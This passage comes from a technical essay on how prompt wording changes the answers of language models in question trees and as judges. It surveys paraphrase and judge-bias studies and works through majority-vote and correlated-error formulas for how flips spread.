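A high upper bound shows only that the probabilities could differ. Liu and Chu therefore ran one prompt through the model, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from the other prompt, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5 4B, the log probability of the correct answer differed between the two prompts by 2.49 on average without the swap, a factor of about 12 in probability. Swapping the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66, swapping it halfway reduced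 it to 1.06, and swapping it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73.

The intervention confirms that the difference in wording affects the answer through these states. This is expected, because the swap gives the model part of the other prompt's computation to continue from. The intervention doesn't show why the states diverge. The comparison with images may also be a little unfair to language models. An image classifier can discard everything except the type of object, while a language model may need to remember the exact wording to quote it or match its style.

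The theory fits some of the pattern in Brittlebench. Typos moved the hidden states furthest, followed in most cases by small formatting errors and then by paraphrases that replaced up to three words. Liu and Chu point out that a typo changes how the model breaks a word into tokens, whereas a light paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. It's harder to see how the theory would explain why paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's performance so much more than Claude's. The experiments were limited to models with at most 4 billion parameters and to one token of the answer. The approximation also assumes that the two states are close together, which is doubtful in the later layers if the distance is large there.

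In most of the models, the choice among 12 templates explained more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the choice of question did. A template that raises the scores of all the options equally doesn't change the answer, so this result doesn't show that the template usually decides it. The result still matters for question trees, because every node may share a template and much of the model's response can depend on it.

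### Changes that should matter

A reliable node is unaffected by prompt changes that preserve the question's meaning but responds to changes that alter it, and the two kinds of change can look very similar. If a parent node sends one question about which design has the maximum cost and another about which has the minimum, the questions may differ by only one word, but they should get different answers.

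Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 50 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. In one condition they swapped a crucial word, such as "max" for "min". In another they deleted more and more of the problem. They then ran the models' code on the tests for the original problem, so code that passed had solved that problem, regardless of what the edited prompt asked for.

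After the word swap, 46% of the programs still passed the original tests, so at most 54% had adapted to the new question. The true share is probably lower, because the 54% includes every failure, and the models had failed about 8% to 15% of the problems before any edits. The models also passed 85% of the time, on average, when up to 90% of the prompt text was removed. Much of this came from the name of the function they had to write, which often reveals the task. With a neutral name, the pass rate fell to 65% for the shortened problems and 34% for those with a swapped word. Reasoning versions of the models were no better at noticing the changed words.

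These are well-known problems, so the models may have learned standard solutions to them during training. That limits how far the result applies to new questions, but a tree can contain familiar questions too. A node would be most likely to answer the wrong question when its subquestion closely resembles a common one but differs in one important way. It could then give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase, and it would look reliable in a test that counted only flips.

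Newer models did much better on an easier test. Li and colleagues wrote ten prompts in which the person or animal faced the greater danger, such as a cat falling from a high balcony while a porcelain cup fell towards a padded box. All nine models in the study helped the person or animal first in at least 85% of their answers, including those that had usually saved the object before. Four of the nine had shown no reliable shift under paraphrase, so for them the two results together are more reassuring than either alone. But the change of facts was hard to miss, and ten prompts can't show how often a model overlooks a single word.

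Sometimes it isn't clear whether a paraphrase should change the answer. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the example of "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub", which differ in meaning if the club is, say, a sports club. In the transit tree, "Which design is cheaper?" and "Which design is cheaper to build?" are interchangeable if the parent question is only about construction. If it is about total cost, the second question leaves out maintenance, and giving both the same answer may be a mistake.

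## How far verdicts change when a model is the judge

A leaf in the transit tree supplies a fact, such as the cost of a tunnel, either recalled or looked up. The node above it judges which of several replies are credible and what they imply together. The judge of a debate does similar work with a transcript. These verdicts could depend on things that don't arise in an ordinary exam question, such as the order and length of the replies or how the instructions described a good answer.

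Results for exam questions therefore don't settle how stable a judge is. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) point out that a judge only picks a label from a small fixed set, so what matters is whether its decision stays the same when the prompt changes. They also note that Hua and colleagues found scores much steadier when a model marks the answers, but that this finding leaves open how much the marking model's own verdicts depend on the prompt.

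### Changing the answers that the judge compares

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues published a broad test of what changes a judge's verdict. Each judge read a question and chose between two answers, one better than the other. Seven judges were language models that explained their choice: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from 2024, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B from 2026. The other eight, including Jev 1.13, were typed decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no text. They could suit a large question tree, because a typical 2026 language model cost 37 times as much per verdict.

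The questions came from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases by Ye and colleagues. About half were maths and science problems with two correct answers, one less clear than the other. The rest were open-ended requests with a preferred and a rejected answer. Lukassen and colleagues changed one thing at a time and calculated the excess flip rate. They called an effect a bias only if its whole 95% interval was above 5 verdicts in 100.

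The table shows how many verdicts in 100 changed, beyond rerun noise.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 language models | Eight decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
| Emotional tone in either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |
| Invented citation in the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
| Invented citation in the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 | 8 to 18 |
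| Padding in the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |

Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, has almost disappeared from the newer language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both tended to favour the first answer, while none of the five 2026 models had a bias by the rule above. All eight decision models had a bias despite instructions to ignore the order, most of them towards the second answer.

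A low excess doesn't make a single verdict reliable. Qwen3.8-27B changed about 15% of its verdicts after a swap and about 9% on a rerun of the same prompt, so its excess over the rerun rate is only about 6 points. Clef, a decision model built on Qwen3.8-27B, changed 14% after a swap and none on a rerun. A node that makes a single call would be about equally likely to get a changed verdict after a swap with either model.

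Emotional tone had the largest effect. When the better answer sounded cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the typical 2026 language model's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. The same tones in the worse answer made almost no difference, so the judges were evidently marking emotional answers down. Tone may not be the whole cause, though, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may have made them less clear. Both answers were correct, and the better one was better only in clarity and coherence, so some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable. Choosing the worse of two correct subanswers would also do a question tree little harm. The experiment doesn't show whether tone can make a judge prefer a wrong answer.

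The newer judges also penalized citations, which GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded. Adding a citation to the better answer lowered the typical 2026 language model's accuracy from 67% to 31%, and adding one to the worse answer raised it to 89%. This penalty may be reasonable, since all the citations were invented and some were implausible. If it also applies to real sources, it would be a problem for a question tree, because a leaf's answer would be judged worse for citing its evidence. The effect of padding is more clearly a fault, since padding the better answer lowered the newer models' accuracy from 97% to 85% even though the instructions told them to ignore length.

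One test broke the reasoning in the better answer, so the verdict should have changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked the flaw in 35 cases out of 100 beyond chance, GPT-4o in 1, and the 2026 language models in 2 to 10. A judge that had become steadier by ignoring the content would have failed this test.

Most changes flipped verdicts mainly when the decision models were unsure. Excluding changes to tone and citations in the better answer, 30% of verdicts flipped when the model had given its choice a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% when it had given more than 0.9. Changes to tone and citations could overturn confident verdicts too. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the probability moved by more than 0.10 on 16% of prompts.

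Changing only the layout of a request also changed some verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues sent the decision models the same text either as one block or with the question and each answer in separate fields. Between the two layouts, under 1% of verdicts differed for Jev and 9% for Clef Flash, which repeated every verdict on a rerun.

### Different judges flip on the same prompts

A second judge is most useful as a check if it makes different mistakes from the first. When Lukassen and colleagues compared pairs of 2026 language models, the second model's verdict flipped on 30% of the prompts where the first model's had flipped, and on 10% of the others. For a language model paired with a decision model, the figures were 27% and 10%, so using a different kind of judge didn't help much. For two language models, the overlap was greatest for emotional tone (81% against 10%) and much smaller for swapped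 answers (14% against 9%).

They also fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of the particular prompt from the effects of the judge and the type of change. The prompt accounted for about 40% of the remaining variation in flips. Prompts that tended to flip language models' verdicts also tended to flip decision models' verdicts, with a correlation of 0.95.

Some overlap is expected, because two answers of nearly equal quality are hard for any judge to rank. Some rewrites may also have made an answer worse, in which case the judges were right to change their verdicts together. People would have to judge the same pairs to show how often that happened. Apart from such cases, if a developer has a second model confirm each verdict, its agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two models' verdicts flipped independently. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a related result by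 Kohli on errors in general, which found that nine leading judges from seven families made such similar mistakes that together they provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

### Rewording the instructions

Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions while keeping the judged material the same. They tested 25 judges on 880 items, using two instructions for each item that were meant to call for the same decision. For example, a judge had to decide whether a statement was "factually correct" under one instruction and "accurate" under the other. They sent each instruction twice to measure how much verdicts varied when the wording stayed the same.

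Rewording changed 18.1 verdicts in 100 beyond that noise when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The other three tasks each had two options, and rewording changed 5.7 verdicts in 100 on whether a statement was true, 4.5 on which of two responses people preferred, and 3.4 on which of two passages was more relevant to a query. Seven of the judges came from one company and may share the same weaknesses. After allowing for this, only the effects on the coherence and truth tasks were reliably larger than two verdicts in 100.

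Much of the difference between the tasks came from the answer scale. Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", which reduced the effect on coherence from 18.1 to 7.4. With five options, a small shift in the judge's assessment can more easily change the rating. Merging the ratings at a different point could give a different reduction. Which figure matters for a tree depends on the aggregation rule. If a parent accepts every summary rated 4 or higher, only changes across that threshold matter, but if it averages the ratings, every one-point change affects the result.

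The excess flip rate understates the effect of wording most for a judge with a lot of rerun noise. Suppose a judge picks option k with probability pₖ under one wording and qₖ under the other. Two runs of the first wording agree with probability Σpₖ², two runs of the second with probability Σqₖ², and one run of each with probability Σpₖqₖ. The agreement lost to rewording is therefore

½(Σpₖ² + Σqₖ²) − Σpₖqₖ = ½ Σ(pₖ − qₖ)².

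If a judge always answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other, the loss is 1. If it answers "yes" 60% of the time to one wording and 40% to the other, its most common verdict also changes, but the loss is only ½(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.04.

When rating coherence, Llama 3 8B repeated all its ratings on a rerun but only 67% when the wording changed, a drop of 33 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated 67% on a rerun and 62% when the wording changed, a drop of only 5 points. DeepSeek was therefore the less consistent judge across the two wordings, even though its drop was much smaller. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret this drop when a judge repeats less than 90% of its verdicts on a rerun.

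The software around a model can have the same effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated 99.8% of its coherence ratings when the researchers called it directly, but only 68% when they used an agent harness (a program that runs the model as an agent), which sent items in batches of 50. In the harness, the apparent effect of wording fell from 21 points to 12, even though the verdicts became less consistent in every respect. A developer should therefore test a judge in the software that the tree will use.

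Nobody independently checked that the two instructions in every pair have the same meaning, so some verdicts might have changed because the instructions differed in meaning. This is a bigger concern for judgments of coherence, where a new phrase might suggest a stricter standard, than for judgments of whether a statement is true. The results also don't provide a simple rule for choosing a judge, since among three Qwen models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the larger ones weren't consistently steadier.

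*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) found that verdicts agreed much less when the instruction was reworded than when the prompt stayed the same. The study tested five models as judges on six kinds of judging task and 12 datasets, with five wordings of each instruction. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.89 on identical prompts. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the paper's breakdown by task, though the text gives an overall figure of 0.24. Agreement across wordings was highest, at 0.69, when the judge had to decide whether an answer followed from the evidence provided, and lowest, at 0.26, when it had to assess the overall quality of a dialogue. This suggests that verdicts depend less on the instruction's wording when the criterion is narrow.

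The 0.89 came from judges at nearly zero temperature. At a temperature of 0.7, identical prompts produced a kappa of only 0.39, about as low as the average across different wordings.

The answer scale made a large difference here too. On yes-or-no tasks, the original instruction produced the same verdict as most of the five wordings 94.7% of the time. On tasks with a scale, it did so only 44% of the time, partly because no score had a majority on 41% of the items. The yes-or-no figure is hard to reconcile with the finding that all five wordings produced the same verdict on only 32% of yes-or-no items. If every wording had differed from the most common verdict as rarely as the original did, all five would have agreed on at least 73%. Either the other wordings differed from it much more often, or the two figures cover different items.

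Subasic and colleagues also had a judge rank four models under each wording. When the judge marked answers for correctness, 43% of ranking positions changed between wordings, while none changed in one test of dialogue. This is surprising because individual verdicts were more consistent for correctness than for dialogue. One possible explanation is that rankings also depend on how close the models are in quality, since a few changed verdicts can reorder similar models.

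The judges in the main experiment were mostly models from 2024 and 2025. Subasic and colleagues argue that newer models have the same problem, but their check on GPT-5.1 measured how well it agreed with GPT-4o, which doesn't show how much its verdicts depend on wording.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. The order of the answers was random, so this figure may include position bias as well as rerun noise. At temperature zero, the figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

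For ten of the questions, Yagubyan also tried a second instruction, with 20 runs for each wording. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Comparing majorities removes much of the random variation between runs, but when a question is nearly a tie, the majority can still change by chance. The second instruction also added step-by-step guidance, so it was more than a paraphrase.

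### When one wording makes the judge stricter

Changed verdicts don't always cancel out. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether six models' responses to 400 potentially harmful requests were harmful. Zhang used 12 prompts, all with the same definition of harm. Six asked the judge to examine each claim separately, and six asked for one overall assessment. In each group of six, three prompts gave the judge an expert persona and three didn't, so each of the four conditions had three wordings.

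For each of the six models, Zhang compared wordings of the same condition and took the largest of four gaps in the share of responses that the judge called harmful. These worst-case gaps averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4.1 to 20.1 for DeepSeek V3. In one condition, the judge called 13.8% of GLM-5's responses harmful when the judge's system prompt began "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content", and 26.6% when it began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses".

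The third wording produced higher rates than the other two in nearly every comparison. Zhang ran each prompt only once, but random variation between runs would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. Zhang suggests that the persona's description made the judge stricter, but the third wording usually had the same effect without a persona, so the description can't be the whole explanation.

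Most of the variation probably came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the total. Their rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts, while no other category's rate varied by more than 5.4. The prompts defined harm in terms of specific, actionable information that enables harmful behaviour, which is hard to apply to a request for song lyrics. The judge may have been most sensitive to wording where its instructions left the standard unclear. The experiment had no human labels, so it can't show which wording was right.

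In a tree whose nodes share a template, a strict wording could make all of them reject too much.

### A judge with two prompts in a debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how a judge's prompt affects debate. Qwen3.5-122B wrote solutions to about 970 programming problems, and a judge decided whether each one was correct. In the single-speaker formats, the judge saw the solution either alone or with Qwen3.5-122B's defence of it. In the two-speaker formats, a critic, also Qwen3.5-122B, first indicated whether it agreed with the solution, and some of these formats then added further rounds of argument.

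The experiment used two sizes of judge with two prompts and kept the solutions and arguments the same. Each score below is the average of how well the judge identified correct solutions and how well it identified incorrect ones, and a perfect score is 1.

| What the judge saw | 35B judge, original prompt | 35B judge, simpler prompt | 122B judge, original prompt | 122B judge, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
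| Solution alone | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Solution and defence | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Solution and critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |

The larger judge's scores barely changed in any format. With the smaller judge, the simpler prompt raised both single-speaker scores by more than 0.08 but left the two-speaker scores nearly unchanged. This almost halved the measured advantage of full debate over a solution with a defence, from 0.140 to 0.073. The original prompt had inflated that advantage by lowering the alternative's score.

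This is encouraging for debate, but it isn't a test of paraphrase, because the simpler prompt removed four instructions: to work through an example, to treat the author's defence as biased, to find a specific failing input before rejecting a solution, and to accept the solution when in doubt. Elasky and colleagues suggest that without a critic, the smaller judge applied the sceptical instructions too strictly and rejected correct solutions.

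The critic may also explain why the debate scores were stable. With a critic present, the judge's score was within 0.03 of the critic's, which suggests that the judge largely adopted the critic's view. The critic's text was the same under both judge prompts, so there was little to change the judge's score. Debate scores may therefore depend on the wording of the critic's prompt instead of the judge's, and testing this would require rewording the critic's prompt as well. Individual verdicts could also have changed in ways that cancelled out in the scores.

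The pattern didn't hold for another family of models. When gpt-oss-20B judged debates between copies of gpt-oss-120B, the simpler prompt lowered the score for full debate from 0.787 to 0.732, and scores for the other three formats also fell. This was partly because the share of readable verdicts in full debates fell from over 99% to 87%, and a parent node can't use an unreadable verdict. The instructions that Elasky and colleagues removed had apparently also helped this judge write its verdict in the required form.

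## Calculating how changed answers spread through a tree

Suppose a developer runs a tree with a reference wording for every question, records each node's answer, then runs the tree again with other wordings. Let p be the chance that a node's answer differs from the recorded one. A value of 0.05 is realistic, since rewording the instructions changed about 3 to 6 verdicts in 100 beyond rerun noise in Bellibatlu and colleagues' two-option tasks. Rerun noise also counts towards p, because the parent node receives the changed answer whatever caused it.

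A new wording may correct a mistake in the recorded answer, so a changed answer isn't necessarily wrong. The calculations therefore measure how much the root's answer depends on wording, not how often it's right. They also assume that every answer is "yes" or "no".

### When every answer has to be "yes"

Imagine that the root asks whether a transit design meets all of its requirements. Each leaf checks one requirement, and the root says "yes" only if every leaf does. Suppose they all say "yes" under the reference wording. Each leaf keeps its answer with probability 1 − p. If the leaves flip independently, all n of them keep their answers with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the root changes with probability

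1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.05, the root's chance of changing is 37% for 9 leaves and 98% for 81, even if the nodes in between combine the answers perfectly. To keep that chance at 5% with 81 leaves, p would have to be about 0.0006.

A "no" at the root is much more stable than a "yes". Suppose one leaf's answer is "no" under the reference wording and the rest are "yes". The root changes only if that leaf flips and the others don't, which has probability p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, or 3.3% for 9 leaves and 0.08% for 81. A large tree of this kind will give "no" for almost every question, and most of its answers will look very consistent. The opposite happens in the chess example, where a single flipped leaf can turn a "no" into a "yes".

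### Majority voting

Now suppose that a node has three children, all of which give the same answer under the reference wording, and that it goes with the majority. The majority changes if exactly two children flip, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³. Adding these gives

p′ = 3p² − 2p³.

A p of 0.05 becomes 0.007 after one vote and about 0.0002 after two. If the developer asked each of the 9 leaf questions three times and had an ordinary program count the votes, the chance that the root changes would fall from 37% to 6%, still assuming independent flips. With 81 leaf questions and the same voting, the chance would be 45%.

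Voting reduces the chance of a change only if the children mostly agree. Suppose two say "yes" and one says "no" under the reference wording. If either "yes" flips alone, the majority changes. The chance of a change is then p² + 2p(1 − p)², or 9.3%, nearly twice the rate for a single child. Voting therefore makes a tree more stable when the children answer the same easy question, but less stable when they split two to one. Answers to three subquestions about usefulness, cost and risk could easily split that way.

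The node that combines the answers may also be a model call, with its own chance d of reporting the opposite of what the majority implies. The parent's answer then changes if the majority changes and the parent reports it correctly, or if the majority stays the same and the parent flips:

p′ = d + (1 − 2d)(3p² − 2p³).

If p and d are both 0.05, p′ is 0.057. Repeating the calculation level by level raises it to about 0.059, where it stays however deep the tree is. Most of that comes from the root's own flips, which voting among its children can't prevent.

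John von Neumann derived this formula in *Probabilistic Logics*, lectures from 1952 that appeared in print in 1956. He wanted to know how a machine, or a brain, could compute reliably with unreliable parts. His formula for the level at which the error settles gives these values for a deep tree:

| Chance that each combining node flips (d) | Chance that the root changes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
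| 10% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 31.1% |
| 16.7% or more | 50% |

At 50%, the root's answer has no connection with its answer under the reference wording. Von Neumann called this "total irrelevance".

To see why the limit is 1/6, write p = ½ − x, so that x measures how far the answer is from a coin toss. Substituting this into the formula gives

x′ = (1 − 2d)(1.5x − 2x³).

A vote multiplies x by less than 1.5, but by nearly that much when x is small. The parent's own flips multiply x by 1 − 2d. When d is 1/6, this factor is 2/3, which cancels the largest possible gain from voting. For any d from 1/6 to ½, x shrinks at every level and approaches zero. The loss can be gradual, so the limit describes deep trees better than shallow ones. For example, if d is 0.2 and the leaves start at p = 0.05, the chance of a change is 30% after three levels and 42% after ten.

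A better aggregation rule wouldn't raise the limit. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, credits Hajek and Weller with proving that 1/6 is the exact limit for formulas whose parts each take three inputs. A formula here is a tree-shaped network in which each part sends its output to only one other part. Unger proved that the limit for two inputs is about 8.9%. When every part's output flips independently at that rate or above, the formula's output can reliably depend on only a limited number of inputs, however many the formula has. Larger votes tolerate more noise. Limits calculated from Sun (2025), *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, are 23% for votes of five and 27% for votes of seven.

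Most effects of rewording instructions on two-option verdicts are well below 1/6, but some other sources of variation come close to or exceed that. In Yagubyan's experiment, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same question. If every combining node flipped at that rate, the rate of changed answers in a deep tree would settle at about 25%. This estimate is rough because 13.6% is an average, and some questions produced far more disagreement than others. The effect of emotional tone on Lukassen and colleagues' judges was well above 1/6, though it would only matter in a tree where subanswers were emotional.

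### Flips that happen together

All of these results assume that each node flips independently. Suppose instead that 3 of the 5 percentage points in p come from shared flips, which change every leaf's answer at once. Call this shared chance s. When no shared flip occurs, each leaf still flips independently with probability u. For the total to remain 0.05, s + (1 − s)u must equal 0.05, which makes u about 0.021. After a majority vote that a program counts, the chance of a change is

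s + (1 − s)(3u² − 2u³) ≈ 0.031.

With independent flips it was 0.007. Adding voters or levels can reduce the second term to almost zero, but it can't bring the total below s, which is 3%.

Shared flips have the opposite effect when every leaf's answer has to be "yes". They lower the root's chance of changing from 37% to 20% with 9 leaves, and from 98% to 82% with 81, because flips that coincide affect fewer runs of the tree. Reducing shared flips is therefore most valuable in trees that rely on voting.

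A tree that uses one model and one template is likely to have many shared flips, because a wording that makes the model stricter, as one of Zhang's did, affects every node. Repeating the same prompt and taking a majority vote doesn't prevent these flips. Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time under the reference wording and 40% of the time under a new one. The majority of 101 calls would be "yes" about 98% of the time under the first wording and 2% under the second, so the vote removes nearly all the rerun noise but leaves the result almost entirely dependent on the wording.

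In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured how often models make the same mistakes. They asked 28 models to approve or reject items in four tasks, such as checking a program or deciding whether evidence supports a claim. To estimate error correlations, they assumed that each verdict depends on whether a hidden score falls above or below a cutoff. The median correlation between repeated samples from one model was 1.00, and the mean was 0.84. Majority votes of three such samples were barely better than single verdicts. The correlation between open models from different families was about 0.6.

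Their formula also gives the error that remains with an unlimited number of equally accurate voters. If it applied to flips, with p = 0.05 and a correlation c, the chance of a change would never fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√c),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This is 1.7% for a correlation of 0.6 and 3.6% for 0.84. The 3% floor in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76, so it isn't an extreme assumption. But Li and Hai studied errors, and a model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording has highly correlated errors and no flips. Their results are better evidence that repeated calls share a model's fixed opinions than that its wording flips coincide. For flips themselves, the most direct evidence is Lukassen and colleagues' finding that different judges tend to flip on the same prompts.

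Another way to express the cost of correlation is to count how many independent votes a group is worth. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), an analysis of voting in competition mathematics, uses the formula

N/(1 + (N − 1)c),

where N is the number of votes and c is now the ordinary correlation between two voters' errors. Eight votes with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of votes with that correlation is worth more than 3.3. In the example with shared flips, the correlation between two leaves' flips is about 0.59, so any number of leaves is worth fewer than two.

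Using several models has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but those that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. If that continues, replacing the models in a tree with better ones will reduce errors but make the remaining errors harder to correct by voting.

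*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), however, argues that errors in several solutions from one model are closer to independent than to perfectly correlated. It points out that voting among such solutions raised accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems by 17.9 percentage points. This is compatible with Li and Hai's results, because a worked solution can go wrong in many ways and the wrong answers may split the vote, while a yes-or-no verdict has only one wrong answer. A leaf that calculates a cost might therefore benefit more from repeated calls than a node that judges whether the cost is acceptable.

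### When an answer changes the next question

The formulas also apply only if the tree keeps its shape. In HCH, a person can read one answer before deciding what to ask next. If Hugh learns that the tunnel would cost $400 million, he might ask how many passengers it would serve, but at $900 million he might ask about a route without a tunnel. The passenger question then has no counterpart in the second tree, so p isn't defined for it. Rewording the root question can also change the tree's shape directly, by leading the model to split the question differently.

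The earlier calculations still apply when the tree's shape doesn't change. If ten answers each determine which questions come next, and each flips independently with probability 0.05, the shape stays the same with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the other 40% of cases, the root's answer might change every time or hardly ever, depending on whether the new questions lead to the same conclusion, and the only way to find out is to run the tree.

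Experiments on agents (models that choose a series of actions) show how often the path changes even when the prompt stays the same. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 200 questions that required them to search for and combine several facts. Each model answered each question ten times from the same prompt, at a temperature of 0.7. The average number of different action sequences per question ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. On half of the questions, Llama's runs first diverged at the second step.

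Models were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they took at most two different paths, and 41% to 65% of the time where they took four or more. This gap is partly because hard questions lead to both more paths and more mistakes. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link between the number of paths and accuracy was still strong for Gemini 3 Pro, weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and absent for Claude. Different paths can also reach the same answer, so a changed path may indicate a mistake but isn't necessarily one.

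Voting over three complete runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2 points. Mehta explains that an early wrong action commits the agent to a wrong path, and that the agent often takes the same path again. If so, a tree has problems both with runs that diverge when they should agree and with runs that agree on a mistake. Some of these apparent shared mistakes were correct answers that the scoring program rejected because their form was slightly different.

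*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that 60% of first divergences happened within the first two steps, and that ambiguous tasks produced the least consistent behaviour. The timing doesn't prove that early steps are especially fragile, because most first divergences would also come early if every step had the same, fairly high chance of diverging. But an early change matters more in a tree, because all of the root's later questions can depend on it. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that runs can diverge even at temperature zero, because small differences in what a tool returns can send an agent down another path.

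### An error model for chains of checked steps

In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues study a chain of N steps instead of a tree. At each step a model proposes a result and a check accepts or rejects it. The chain keeps the first accepted result, and it stops if the check rejects R attempts in a row. Let b be the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, and a the highest chance that an accepted result is wrong, given that everything before it was correct. Then

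P(every step is correct) ≥ [(1 − bᴿ)(1 − a)]ᴺ.

More attempts bring bᴿ close to zero but leave a unchanged. With unlimited attempts, the guarantee becomes (1 − a)ᴺ, the same formula as for a tree whose leaves must all be "yes", with a in place of p. Liu and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 100 steps, up to 12 attempts at each, b = 0.5 and a = 0.0002. The whole chain then has at least a 95.6% chance of being correct. If a were 0.05, the guarantee would be below 1%.

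The model measures errors, so each step must have a correct answer, and a question like "Which design is better?" may not have one. The model also assumes the worst case, in which no later step repairs a mistake, whereas a majority vote can outvote one. But it handles dependence between steps better than the tree formulas do. A later step may depend on earlier results, because the bounds apply to whatever correct history the chain has reached. This covers some changes in subquestions, provided the number of steps stays fixed. However, a and b must hold for every such history, including those with unlucky wordings, and an average flip rate from a benchmark can't establish that.

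The requirement on b looks doubtful given the paper's own data. Eight models attempted 250 pairs of maths problems, and an attempt succeeded only if it solved both problems. GPT-OSS-120B solved 36.8% of the pairs within 8 attempts and 38.4% within 128. If every attempt at every pair had been equally likely to succeed, it should have solved more than 99% within 128. Most pairs were evidently far harder for the model than the rest, and a perfect check would have rejected nearly every attempt at them. Each problem alone would be an easier step than the pair, and the sampling settings may have differed between the two figures, but neither is likely to explain the gap between 38.4% and 99%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't test the guarantee.

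DeepSeek-R1-1.5B solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on its first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts, slightly more than the 93% expected if every attempt at every problem had an independent 8% chance of success. It solved none of the base-7 multiplications with seven or more digits. A developer therefore can't tell from a low success rate whether asking again will help.

An appendix to the paper describes how mistakes might build on each other. If each earlier error adds to the chance of a later one, step t fails with a probability of roughly

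q(1 + k)ᵗ⁻¹,

where q is the failure rate when everything before was correct and k is the strength of the effect. With q = 0.05 and k = 0.1, the tenth step would fail about 12% of the time. Liu and colleagues didn't fit either number to data. The formula is also a poor description of a tree that changes shape, since it assumes the same list of steps throughout.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) reaches a more optimistic result for a chain that takes a vote at every step. The number of calls needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. This holds only if the correct result is more probable than any other by a fixed margin at every step. If a prompt's wording makes a wrong answer the most probable at even one step, extra votes there make the mistake more likely, and the chain, as the paper models it, never recovers.

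## Testing a whole tree of model calls

When rewording a question can change its subquestions, a developer has to run the whole tree to find out how much the final answer depends on wording. Rewording the root question and comparing only the final answers would not show why an answer changed. The model might have split the question differently, or it might have combined the same subanswers differently.

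### A test with four arms

A developer can separate these causes by running the tree under four conditions, or arms:

- Rerun the tree with nothing changed.
- Reword the root question and let the model decompose it afresh.
- Reword the root question but keep the subquestions from an earlier run.
- Keep the root question and the decomposition, and reword only the leaf questions.

Suppose the developer writes 10 wordings of each root question and runs the tree five times with each, letting the model decompose the question afresh every time. Each question then has 50 runs, which form 100 pairs with the same wording and 1,125 pairs with different wordings. Suppose 92% of same-wording pairs agree, but only 78% of different-wording pairs do. Rerun noise is 8% and the flip rate is 22%, so the excess flip rate is 14 points. Because runs with the same wording nearly always agree, most of this excess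 must come from wordings that each give a steady answer that differs from the answer other wordings give.

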